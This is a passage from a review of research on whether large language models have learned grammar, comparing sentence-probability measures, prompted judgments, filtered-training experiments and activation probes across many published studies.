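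The exception was center embedding, in which clauses sit inside other clauses. One ungrammatical example begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and ends "was stolen later", omitting the verb "won" that should go with "the athlete". People miss such gaps too, and participants in Dentella and colleagues' study judged these sentences correctly only 47.1% of the time.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also compared how much more surprising each sentence was than its partner with the share of participants who accepted that sentence. The correlations were −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models. Most people accept the grammatical sentences and reject the ungrammatical ones, so a model that only assigned higher surprisal to the ungrammatical sentence in each pair would already produce a strong correlation. Comparing surprisal gaps with rating differences in the *Linguistic Inquiry*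 pairs better tests whether their sizes match.

Some of the original labels are also debatable. For instance, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had labelled ungrammatical.

The task had also differed slightly, because participants pressed one of two keys while the models answered freely. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave the models the participants' instructions, with C for correct and N for not correct, the bias towards "yes" disappeared for every model except text-davinci-002. A bias that depends on the form of the answer is unlikely to come from what a model has learned about grammar. The two older models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the participants.

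### The reply, and the search for a cutoff

In *Reply to Hu et al.*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) wrote that the new test had changed both the materials and the task. More than half of the sentences were new, and the models had to compare two sentences, whereas people had judged one at a time. They argued that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, some cutoff should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff they could find classified 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same as the models' accuracy when asked for judgments.

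*Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024), a longer article, extends the analysis to 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The best cutoffs correctly classified 55% to 61% of sentences on BLiMP and on materials from the original dispute.

The theory of messages and errors by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues would predict such figures even for a model that has learned the grammar. In the earlier example, an error adds 10 bits and messages have a standard deviation of 15 bits, so the best cutoff lies 5 bits, or a third of a standard deviation, from each group's average. It would classify only about 63% of sentences correctly. A result near 60% therefore cannot show whether a model has learned the rules, but it does show that the surprisal of a single sentence is a poor substitute for people's yes-or-no judgments.

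Leivada and colleagues also objected, fairly, to how Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had coded the answers. One model, told to reply with C or N, instead wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu, Mahowald and colleagues counted as a correct C. When all such replies were counted as wrong, people were again more accurate than the two older models. Leivada and colleagues accept that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better, but point out that the test sentences were online by then, so the newer models might have seen them.

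### What answering a question requires

To say whether a sentence is grammatical, a model has to interpret the question, apply what it has learned to the sentence, and answer in the requested form, and it can fail at any of these steps. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate this with the words "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after these words, or can quote the words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and measure the same probabilities after the question. The two measurements would match if the model reported its own predictions perfectly, but its training doesn't guarantee that it will.

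They compared measuring probabilities directly with three ways of asking the model, using three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models. The tasks were predicting a sentence's last word, choosing the more plausible of two words (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judging one sentence at a time, and choosing the better sentence of a pair. The last two tasks used 735 sentence pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP.

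Measuring the probabilities directly nearly always did best. The answers matched the probabilities less closely as the question became less like simple word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks a grammatical generalization.

Hu and Levy's experiment on single sentences has the imbalance that Leivada and colleagues later criticized. The probability score compared two sentences, while a model's answers counted as right only if it separately accepted the grammatical sentence and rejected the ungrammatical one. Their experiment on pairs removes this difference by presenting both sentences in one question. Models that scored above chance did better on pairs than on single sentences, but measuring probabilities directly still generally did better. The models were small or old, and the questions included no worked examples, which might have helped.

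Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities are analogous to what Chomsky calls competence, the underlying knowledge of a language, and its answers to performance, what a speaker does on a given occasion. Katzir rejects this kind of defence, arguing that more time would not let a model correct its errors, so they reflect a lack of competence. But a model that ranks a pair correctly by probability and then gives the wrong answer must contain some information that the answer did not use, whether or not that information counts as competence.

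### Better ways of asking

A bias towards "yes" matters much less if the researcher compares the probability of "Yes" between two sentences. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the grammatical sentence and 0.7 for the ungrammatical one. It answers "yes" to both, so its accuracy is 50%, but it correctly gives "Yes" a higher probability for the grammatical sentence.

Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, tried this method and eight others. One of the others puts each sentence after a statement such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and then compares log-probabilities as usual. The table gives accuracy on BLiMP for four of the methods, with the last three columns averaged over five wordings.

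| Model | Sentence alone | Sentence after the statement | Choosing A or B | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 79.6% | 84.4% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 77.1% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral, base | 82.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% | 84.1% |
| Mixtral, instruction-tuned | 82.3% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2, base | 80.4% | 83.9% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 79.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% | 86.8% |

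The probability of "Yes" was the best measure for five of the six models, and the added statement worked better than the sentence alone for all of them. On a Chinese benchmark, the added statement was best throughout. So raw sentence probability is not always the better measure, even for base models.

The statement is identical for both sentences and comes first, so its own log-probability cancels. The result is still a surprisal gap, measured in a different context. The theory of messages and errors may explain why this context helps. The gap grows as errors become rarer, and a writer who announces a grammatical sentence is less likely to follow it with an ungrammatical one. If the announcement lowered the chance of an error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, every gap would grow by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The model would then get some pairs right that it had gotten wrong because of a rare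 word or an extra token.

The probability of "Yes" is less sensitive to token counts than the added statement is. The correlation between a model's success on a BLiMP pair and the difference in length between the two sentences was −0.019 with "Yes" and −0.118 with the statement. "Yes" did better on subject–verb agreement and the statement on ellipsis. When Ide and colleagues combined the two methods by voting, Qwen2 reached 90.2%. They compare this with a human score of 88.6%, which they describe as a majority vote, but 88.6% is the score for individual crowd workers, which is lower than the majority-vote score.

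These results do not show that the models can judge single sentences, because comparing the probability of "Yes" between two sentences is still a paired test. A model that answers "Yes" to every sentence can pass it.

A model's answers can be biased toward a position, just as they can be biased toward "yes". Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, gave 19 models 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences and asked which sentence in each pair followed the standard language, A or B. They then swapped the sentences and asked again. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs, so they almost always chose the same letter.

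Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that when such models are asked, their accuracy reflects position instead of grammar. This is true of any single answer, but the paper's accuracy score averages the model's preference over the two orders, which removes a constant bias. Suppose a model favours the letter A by 3 units of log-probability and the standard sentence by 0.5. Its margin for the standard sentence is 3.5 when that sentence is A and −2.5 when it is B, so it answers "A" both times. The average margin is still 0.5 in favour of the standard sentence, whereas a preference for the letter alone would average zero.

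One base model with 12 billion parameters scored 84.6% this way and 80.1% by sentence probability, although its choice changed with the order of the two sentences in four out of five pairs. The 84.6% is probably evidence that the model is sensitive to the standard. Four models chose the same sentence in both orders in more than 60% of pairs. Three of them showed no significant difference between the two methods, and the fourth scored higher by sentence probability.

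The Ukrainian pairs also include cases where sentence probability is the less suitable measure, because the standard form of an expression is sometimes rarer than the form most speakers use. For one expression meaning "to raise an issue", models not specially trained on Ukrainian gave the standard form the higher probability only 16% of the time. Their probabilities reflect usage accurately, but the benchmark's labels follow reference books. A model could learn the recommended form and give it when asked, while its probabilities still follow usage.

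### Do answers track the model's own probabilities?

If a model's answers came from the same source as its probabilities, the two should agree, including on the sentence pairs the model gets wrong. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 pairs from BLiMP and *Linguistic Inquiry* and eight wordings of the question. For each pair, they calculated the difference in log-probability between the two sentences and the model's preference between the two possible answers. When the question presented both sentences, they averaged the preference over both orders.

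A match between a model's answers and its log-probabilities would not by itself show that the model can report on its own state. Two models trained on similar text assign high surprisal to many of the same sentences, so one model's answers will partly predict the other's probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a near-identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

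Song and colleagues found no evidence of self-knowledge. Asking a model which of two sentences was better and comparing the probabilities it gave them were both accurate methods, but their results agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Song and colleagues then looked for self-knowledge in the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed most. On these, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and its answers predicted a near-identical model's probabilities about as well as its own. A simpler task, choosing the likelier next word, gave the same result. The study did not test closed models, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might produce a different outcome.

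They treat sentence probabilities as the model's real linguistic knowledge and conclude that the answers depend on something else. But word frequency and token count also affect differences in sentence probability, and they shouldn't affect an answer about grammar, so the probabilities may cause some of the mismatch. The results for large models fit this reading. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate by probability, while larger ones were more accurate when asked, so a large model's answer is sometimes the better guide to which sentence is grammatical.

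### What would be a fair comparison?

Leivada and colleagues want people and models to take the same test. People can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so a model that needs a second sentence differs from them. Nobody can measure the probabilities in a person's head, so comparing a model's probabilities with people's judgments means comparing two different things. Dentella and colleagues add that if critics may reject any test that models fail, the claim that models have human-like grammar cannot be refuted.

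The other side replies that the same test can make different demands on people and models. An adult who volunteers for an experiment understands the question and can press the right key, so a wrong answer probably means they misjudged the sentence. That assumption is unsafe for a model, particularly a small one. Dentella and colleagues checked it for people by adding two easy sentences, "The new door is red" and a scrambled version, and excluding 14 volunteers who did not get them right every time. They describe no such check for the models. They argue that the models must have understood because the interface issued no error message, but a model can misunderstand a question and still produce an answer.

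The claim can still be refuted when it is tested with pairs, since models can fail on them, as several did on Lan and colleagues' parasitic gaps. People can be tested on pairs too. The crowd workers who checked BLiMP also chose between two sentences, so that benchmark gives a direct comparison on the same task. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues could have collected the same kind of choices from people for the 80 sentences in the dispute. Without those choices, their accuracy figures show that the models' probabilities respond to the rules, but only weakly support the description "human-like".

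The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can replace a native speaker as a judge of sentences, the model should judge single sentences, after passing a check that it understands the task. If the claim is that its predictions follow a rule, people and models should both see pairs of sentences. A third option is the probe that Wang and colleagues trained, which classifies single sentences better than probability does, without asking the model for a judgment.

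Studies can also go wrong by using different methods on different models, because a difference in results could then come from the training or from the method. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) scores a base model by surprisal but asks instruction-tuned models to choose, and notes that the two methods measure different things. It reduces the risk by using both methods on GPT-4o mini.

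### Graded judgments

So far the comparisons have treated sentences as either right or wrong, but people's acceptability ratings vary by degree. Some researchers have proposed that grammar, word frequency and everything else affect these ratings only by making a sentence more or less surprising. In *Can Syntactic Log-Odds Ratio Predict Acceptability and Satiation?*, Lu, Merchan and colleagues (2024) tested this idea using SLOR from the smallest version of GPT-2, which they chose because its surprisal predicts human reading times better than that of the larger versions.

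Across 19 types of sentence from earlier rating experiments, SLOR explained 30% of the variance in people's ratings (a correlation of about 0.55). Lau and colleagues got a similar result with an older network.

Lu and colleagues then looked at satiation, the tendency of people to rate an odd sentence higher after seeing more sentences like it. They used three kinds of island violation:

- "What does the tourist wonder whether the lion attacked?"
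- "What does the janitor think a bottle of can remove the stain?"
- "Who does the king believe the claim that the prince envied?"

With exposure, people's ratings rise for all three kinds of island violation, but most slowly for the third. To imitate this exposure, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on 45 sentences, 15 of them island violations of one kind. SLOR rose for all three kinds, but least for the second and about equally for the first and third. Sentences of the third kind always contained the words "believe the claim that", which the model could have learned to expect. Varying the words made the increases smaller but did not change their order.

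Exposure to one construction also affects others differently in people and in the model. People who see one kind of island violation become more tolerant of another, while seeing ordinary yes-or-no questions has less effect. Training the model on yes-or-no questions raised the score of the second kind of violation more than training it on the first kind did.

Lu and colleagues present this as a challenge to the idea that surprisal alone accounts for acceptability, but not as a definitive refutation. They tested one small model and one formula, and formulas with corrections fitted to human ratings do better. Further training is also a crude stand-in for reading. Placing the earlier sentences in the model's context would be closer to what participants experienced.

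Context also affects human ratings. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a study by Lau and colleagues in which people rated sentences within a text. Low ratings rose and high ratings fell compared with ratings of isolated sentences. A model's surprisal for an isolated sentence should therefore be compared with ratings of isolated sentences.

A measure that isolates one construction can track graded ratings more closely. For each of its joined verb phrases, such as "went out and bought", *Causal Drawbridges* averages the difference of differences over 400 sets of sentences, which removes much of the influence of individual words. The correlation between this average and people's ratings ranges from 0.54 to 0.80, depending on the model.

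Şenşekerci and Gurak (2026), in *How Surprising Is Unacceptable?*, made a similar comparison for a rule of Polish. An object that would normally be in the accusative case takes the genitive when the verb is negated, so "I am eating a pear" has "gruszkę" and "I am not eating a pear" has "gruszki". The rule usually applies even if the negated verb is not the one that takes the object, as in "I am not planning to eat a pear". In three experiments with 87, 73 and 57 native speakers, they tested which verbs allow this, and they compared the speakers' ratings with surprisal from two Polish base models.

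For some of the verbs, the table gives the accusative version's rating and surprisal minus the genitive version's. The surprisal is from the larger model, and both measures run from 0 to 1. The measures agree when the two differences have opposite signs, since a worse sentence should have a lower rating and a higher surprisal.

| Negated verb | Difference in people's ratings | Difference in surprisal |
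|---|---|---|
| Regular verbs | −0.403 | +0.124 |
| Modal verbs | −0.603 | +0.156 |
| "udać się" (succeed) | −0.689 | +0.122 |
| "wystarczyć" (be enough) | −0.288 | +0.002 |
| "grzech" (a sin, used as a verb) | +0.250 | −0.118 |

The model's preferences usually went in the same direction as people's. It even matched their preference for the accusative after "grzech", one of four similar words that together appear in this construction only 19 times in a corpus of 250 million words. It missed the preference after "wystarczyć" entirely. Across individual sentences, the correlations between ratings and surprisal ranged from −0.26 to −0.49.

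The differences in surprisal were also much smaller than the differences in ratings, and Şenşekerci and Gurak conclude that frequency and acceptability may not be reducible to a single dimension. Part of the mismatch may come from how they scaled the measures, setting the lowest value of each to 0 and the highest to 1. The sentences differ in vocabulary and topic, which spreads surprisal widely, so the same grammatical contrast takes up a smaller share of the surprisal scale than of the rating scale, even if the model is as sensitive to the rule as people are. Correlating the surprisal gap with the rating difference across sentence pairs would avoid this problem.

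## Tests of whether a preference rests on a rule

A model can give the grammatical sentence of a pair the lower surprisal without having learned any rule, because similar strings of words may have appeared in its training text. "The dog barks" is common in ordinary text and "The dog bark" is rare, so a model that had only memorized three-word strings would get that pair right. Researchers have tried to rule this out by testing models on unfamiliar material, by removing a construction from the training text before testing for it, and by looking for a marker of grammaticality in a model's internal activations.

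### Word sequences and unfamiliar words

N-gram models only count word sequences, so they show how far memory for such sequences can go. In the sentence "The author who lives near the old guards is tired", a 5-gram model predicts the verb from only the previous four words, "near the old guards", so it gives "is" the same probability whether the subject was "author" or "authors". If half of the test sentences have a singular subject and half a plural one, with the same four words before the verb, the model must score exactly 50%.

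A neural model that does well on these sentences is therefore using information from further back. On BLiMP as a whole, the 5-gram model scores 61.2% and GPT-2 scores 81.5%, which gives a rough idea of how much GPT-2 adds to local counts. But beating an n-gram model shows only that the neural model isn't relying solely on memorized strings of up to n words. A neural network treats similar words alike, so it can extend "guards are" to "sentries are". It can also follow a shortcut that works at any distance, such as matching the verb to the first noun.

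A model can rely less on memory when the test sentences are nonsense. In 2018, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues took real sentences and replaced the content words with random words of the same part of speech and grammatical form. By this method, "The author near the guards is tired" could become "The carpet near the opinions is fluent". Hardly anyone has written that string, and its meaning gives no hint about the verb. The researchers' LSTMs did worse on the nonsense sentences than on the originals, but much better than chance. The words are still familiar, though, so a model can use what it has learned about "carpet" and "opinions" separately. Graichen and colleagues note in their review that accuracy on agreement and some other constructions often falls when the words are rare or invented.

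In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested language models on words that were rare in their training text. They used eight model designs, each trained once on each of the two BabyLM texts, which have 10 million and 100 million words. With access to these texts, they could count how often each word occurred in training, from more than 512 times down to once. Some tests used forms that never occurred, such as the plural of a noun that the text contains only in the singular.

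Their benchmark uses sets of four sentences. For agreement, one set is:

- The strategist analyzes. (grammatical)
- The strategists analyze. (grammatical)
- The strategists analyzes. (ungrammatical)
- The strategist analyze. (ungrammatical)

The model has to rank the first sentence above the third and the second above the fourth. Both comparisons swap "strategist" and "strategists", so a general preference for the singular noun helps with one and hurts with the other. This balance matters in practice. Algayres and colleagues tested word forms, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and found a correlation of 0.93 between word frequency and accuracy for models trained on the larger text. When they scored ordinary pairs instead, the correlation was −0.34.

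The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most frequent and the rarest words.

| Test | Example of an error | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | The boat is sleeping on the mat. | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Word form | He couldn't sleeping last night. | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement | The strategists analyzes. | 12.6 | 7.9 |

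Accuracy on agreement depends least on word frequency, and for models trained on 100 million words the correlation was not statistically significant. White and Arase found much the same in far larger models, which lost accuracy on facts about particular verbs but not on agreement. One would expect this if a model had learned agreement as a pattern covering all nouns but had to learn each noun's meaning separately.

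The result is weaker evidence about which noun the model matches the verb to. In the harder version of the test, a phrase separates the subject from the verb, as in "The strategist that can be trusted, analyzes", but that phrase usually contains no other noun, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would usually pass.

A model may also be relying on the noun's ending instead of knowing its number. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a tokenizer that splits off the plural "s" lets a model detect a mismatch without recognizing the noun. To test this, they trained models that read text letter by letter. These models did better on word forms and agreement than models that read whole words, and they lost little accuracy on rare words. English speakers rely on endings too, but they also know that "lens" is singular. The benchmark can hardly identify models that lack this knowledge,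 because a program creates the benchmark's plurals by adding "s" to nouns.

Another reason for caution is that a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the sentences, and Algayres and colleagues kept only the sets that the same model could solve. Tang and Qu's finding about BLiMP suggests that such a filter removes some pairs that people find easy and models find hard.

### Removing a construction from the training text

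Researchers can't be sure that a model trained on much of the web hasn't seen a given phrase. With a small model, they can delete every example of a construction from the training text, train the model from scratch, and test it on that construction. If it still prefers the grammatical version, the preference must come from other sentences.

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studies the English pattern in "a beautiful five days". The pattern is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun but "days" is plural, and because the adjective comes before the number instead of after it. It is also rare. A search program found 2,448 examples among the 11.5 million utterances of the 100-million-word BabyLM text, or about 0.02%.

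They tested each model on 2,027 sentences that contain the pattern and that people had rated above 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. None of these phrases was in the training text. For each one, the model had to give the correct phrase a higher SLOR than all four damaged versions:

- a five beautiful days
- beautiful five days
- a five days
- a beautiful days

Accuracy was about 70% with the full training text and 47% after Misra and Mahowald removed all 2,448 examples. Two much larger models, GPT-2 XL and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored 78% and 83%.

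Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin tosses. But the four comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same correct phrase. A model that scored the five versions at random would put the correct one first a fifth of the time, so 20% is a fairer baseline. The 47% result is well above both. The n-gram models, which looked at two or four words at a time, scored 0%, so they preferred at least one damaged version of every test phrase.

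To test whether models can learn any word order this way, Misra and Mahowald replaced the real examples with the same words in an order that English never uses, as in "ninety whopping a pages", and trained new models on the altered text. These models scored about 37% on the invented order after seeing it more than 2,000 times, while models that had never seen the real order scored 47% on the real order. Something else in English therefore supports "a beautiful five days" but not "ninety whopping a pages".

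To find out what that was, they removed other constructions along with the target, and each time added enough text that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

| Also removed | Example | Sentences affected | Effect on the score of "a beautiful five days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern after words like "the" | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple", "a dozen" with a plural noun | a few plums | 55,373 | Large fall |
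| All plural measurements treated as one unit, including the row above | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | Large fall |
| Enough sentences to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | | 571,874 | Large fall |
| Random sentences, as a control | | 571,874 | Smaller fall than in the three rows above |

The second and third rows are the best evidence that the models generalize from one construction to another. Phrases like "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time" treat several things as a single quantity, as "a beautiful five days" does. Removing them made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. A four-word n-gram model showed no such effect.

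The fourth row has a simpler explanation. In the original text, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days" regardless of what the model knows about quantities. The n-gram model responded strongly to this change. Part of the 47% therefore comes from a local pattern, though a model that had learned only that pattern would still have to prefer the original to the other three damaged versions.

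Two further checks support the main result. The search program could have missed some examples, although it found 17 of the 18 in a sample that Misra and Mahowald had labelled by hand. To estimate the effect of missed examples, they replaced only some of the real examples with an invented word order, so that the text contained a small number of stray examples of one kind. Even 300 of these hardly changed the scores. The models trained without the construction still gave low scores to phrases like "a blue five pencils", which people reject because "blue" describes each pencil, not the group.

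Seeing examples of a construction still helps a great deal, as the gap between 47% and 70% shows, and varied examples help more. When Misra and Mahowald kept only half of the examples, models learned more from the half with many different adjectives and nouns than from the half that repeated a few. This suggests that the models treat the adjective and noun as open slots rather than storing whole phrases.

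One construction may be a special case. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to many of the constructions in BLiMP, writing filters for them and training both LSTMs and transformers on the filtered texts. One filter removes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "The author near the guards is tired". A model trained on the remaining text has seen verbs agree with simple subjects, and it has seen phrases like "the author near the guards" in other positions, such as the object of "saw", but it has never seen a verb agree with such a phrase. According to Jumelet, filtering had only a small effect on grammaticality judgments for both kinds of network.

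If filtering has a small effect, the model may have combined the two kinds of evidence into a general rule, or it may pass the BLiMP sets by a shortcut that the filter left in place. For example, matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence works for simple subjects and subjects with a prepositional phrase, and it does not lower scores on BLiMP's agreement sets. Filtering shows that a model did not memorize the construction, but finding out what it learned instead requires a well-chosen test.

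The method also works for preferences between two grammatical sentences. English speakers can say "Sam gave presents to the children" or "Sam gave the children presents", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) describes models that still showed this preference after training on text without sentences of either type, so its source must be more general. One candidate is the tendency of English to put long phrases late in a sentence, whatever the verb. Examples of the construction in the training text also affected the models' preferences.

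Other preferences depend more on memory. The same paper cites research finding that models mostly repeat the order they have seen for joined nouns, such as "peanut butter and jelly", and show little sign of human-like preferences for new pairs. This is unsurprising, since the order of such pairs is largely a convention about particular words. Earlier work found that both kinds of evidence matter for the order of adjectives, as in "big black boxes".

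These experiments are expensive because every change to the training text requires training new models, usually several, since results vary between runs. So far researchers have mostly used small models and about 100 million words of text, and the results may not describe how a model trained on trillions of words arrives at its preferences. A model trained on more text has more examples to memorize, but also more indirect evidence to generalize from.

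### Training a classifier on activations

The experiments so far use a model's probabilities. Probes are simple classifiers that instead use its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. If a probe can classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical from these numbers, the model has computed something that distinguishes them.

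Wang and colleagues built their probe without using any sentence that a linguist had labelled. The procedure had five steps:

1. Collect 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and out-of-copyright books.
2. Damage a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. For example, "It was jolly of you to make up your mind to come" becomes "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come".
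3. Run all the sentences through a base model and save the activations at the last token, usually the full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence.
4. Train a logistic regression on 80% of the data. It learns one weight for each number in the activations, and the weighted sum gives the probability that the sentence is an original.
5. Use the remaining 20% to choose the best layer and settings, then test the probe on existing benchmarks without further training.

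The damaged sentences are not always ungrammatical, since deleting a word can leave a grammatical sentence. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 of them, and it judged about 94% ungrammatical.

The table compares the probe with average log-probability per token for two of the six models. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, is a set of about 10,700 single sentences from linguistics publications, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

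| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, log-probability | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | OLMo 3 7B, log-probability | OLMo 3 7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 |

The probe improves most over log-probability on single sentences, where differences in topic and vocabulary make log-probability less accurate. An AUC of 0.76 is still far from reliable, since a random ungrammatical sentence scores higher than a random grammatical one about a quarter of the time.

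Within BLiMP, the probe beat log-probability for all six models on argument structure (Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65% to 85%) and on polarity items (from 71% to 91%). These are the sets whose pairs differ in a content word or an adverb, such as "disturbing" and "boasting" or "clearly" and "ever", so the probabilities of those words distort the comparison. Log-probability was better for all six models on ellipsis and on the agreement of words like "herself", where it was already 98% or 99% accurate.

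The probe did worse than log-probability on plausibility. This is informative because random insertions and deletions also make sentences nonsensical, so the probe could have learned to detect odd meanings. If it had, it should have done well on sentences like "The actor won the battle".

The English probe also worked in other languages. For Gemma 2 9B, its AUC was 0.83 on Swedish sentences, where log-probability scored 0.66, and 0.65 on Russian sentences, where log-probability scored 0.47. Matched pairs in Dutch were an exception, with log-probability slightly ahead. A probe that had learned only English word-order statistics would probably not transfer to Russian, where word order is much freer.

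### A simpler probe and tests of what it detects

A classifier with thousands of weights can find patterns that happen to separate its training examples. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Jane Li and Najoung Kim used a mass-mean probe, which requires almost no fitting. They took the activations at the final token and subtracted the average activation for that token so that the choice of punctuation mark had no effect. They then averaged the results separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probe is the difference between the two averages, a direction in activation space. A new sentence counts as grammatical if its activations point in that direction.

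Suppose, as a made-up example, that each activation has only two numbers, and that the average activation is (1, 0.5) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −0.5) for ungrammatical ones. The difference between the averages is (2, 1). For a new sentence with activation (0.5, −0.4), the probe multiplies each number in the difference by the matching number in the activation and adds the results, which gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.6. This is above zero, so the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical.

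Li and Kim fitted such probes on 1,600 sentences at a time from the LI-Adger dataset and tested them on all 67 BLiMP sets, using 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They counted a probe as successful on a set if its accuracy was reliably higher than that of probes fitted to shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. Probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 sets for the smallest model, Pythia 14M, and on 63 for Qwen3 14B. Shared vocabulary or sentence patterns are unlikely to explain these successes, since the fitting sentences came from linguistics papers and the test sentences from templates.

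However, a result could count as a success with modest accuracy. The five models with the strongest results averaged about 67% on English, where guessing gives 50%. When Li and Kim used the probe to choose between the two sentences of a pair, it was less accurate than choosing by probability in small models, by up to 13.4 points, and more accurate in some large ones, by up to 6.9 points.

Some BLiMP sets have labels for the word at which the sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Probes worked at that word but not at the word before it. A probe fitted to one construction usually worked on others too, especially at the final token, but it was more accurate on its own.

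In the most important check, Li and Kim fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked only probability should have dropped to chance, but accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in some models it rose. This is much stronger evidence than the weak correlation Wang and colleagues found between probe scores and log-probability.

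Grammaticality was harder to separate from plausibility. Li and Kim tested probes for grammaticality on datasets whose sentences differ in properties such as plausibility, truth or how easy the scene is to imagine, and tested probes for those properties on grammaticality datasets. About 11% of the probes succeeded in each direction, compared with 56% when a probe for one grammatical construction was tested on another. The two kinds of signal therefore partly overlap.

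To see whether the overlap was responsible for the probes' success, they removed it. If θ is the direction for grammaticality and φ the direction for the other properties, the corrected direction is:

θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / φ · φ) × φ

This subtracts the part of θ that points along φ. With θ = (2, 1) from the example and φ = (0, 1), the result is (2, 0), which no longer responds to φ. The corrected probes did about as well as the originals. When Li and Kim instead removed the average direction of other grammaticality probes, accuracy fell to chance, which shows that the method can remove a signal that is present.

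Li and Kim took probes fitted on plausible sentences and tested them on SCaMP's implausible sentences, which describe things that make no sense, whether or not the sentence is grammatical. Accuracy fell by only about one point on average. A probe that detected only general oddness would have rejected all the implausible sentences and scored near 50%.

### Why a model need not use what a probe finds

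If the structure that probes find in a model's activations explains how the model chooses between sentences, models in which that structure is clearer should do better on minimal pairs. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 32 models, using probes for sentence structure rather than grammaticality.

Linguists often draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The farmer near the clerks knows many people", "farmer" is linked to "knows". "Clerks" is next to "knows" in the sentence but two links away in the tree, because it is linked to "farmer". A structural probe transforms the activations so that the distance between any two words matches the number of links between them. Its score is the share of links in the correct tree that can be recovered from these distances.

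Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of tree probe for each model on newspaper sentences, applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, and checked whether models with higher probe scores also had higher BLiMP accuracy. None of the three showed a significant relationship, and the standard structural probe explained only about 5% of the differences in accuracy between models. For individual constructions, the tree probes gave a significant result only for words like "herself", which may be a coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover how similar two words are in meaning, which should have nothing to do with grammar, and it predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms.

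With only 32 models, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but comparisons within each model also suggest little or no relationship. For four difficult BLiMP sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the one link that decides the pair, such as the link between subject and verb. On three of them, for most models, the probe on a sentence and the model on the pair both succeeded or both failed only 40% to 60% of the time. If the two were unrelated and the model got half of the pairs right, this would happen 50% of the time.

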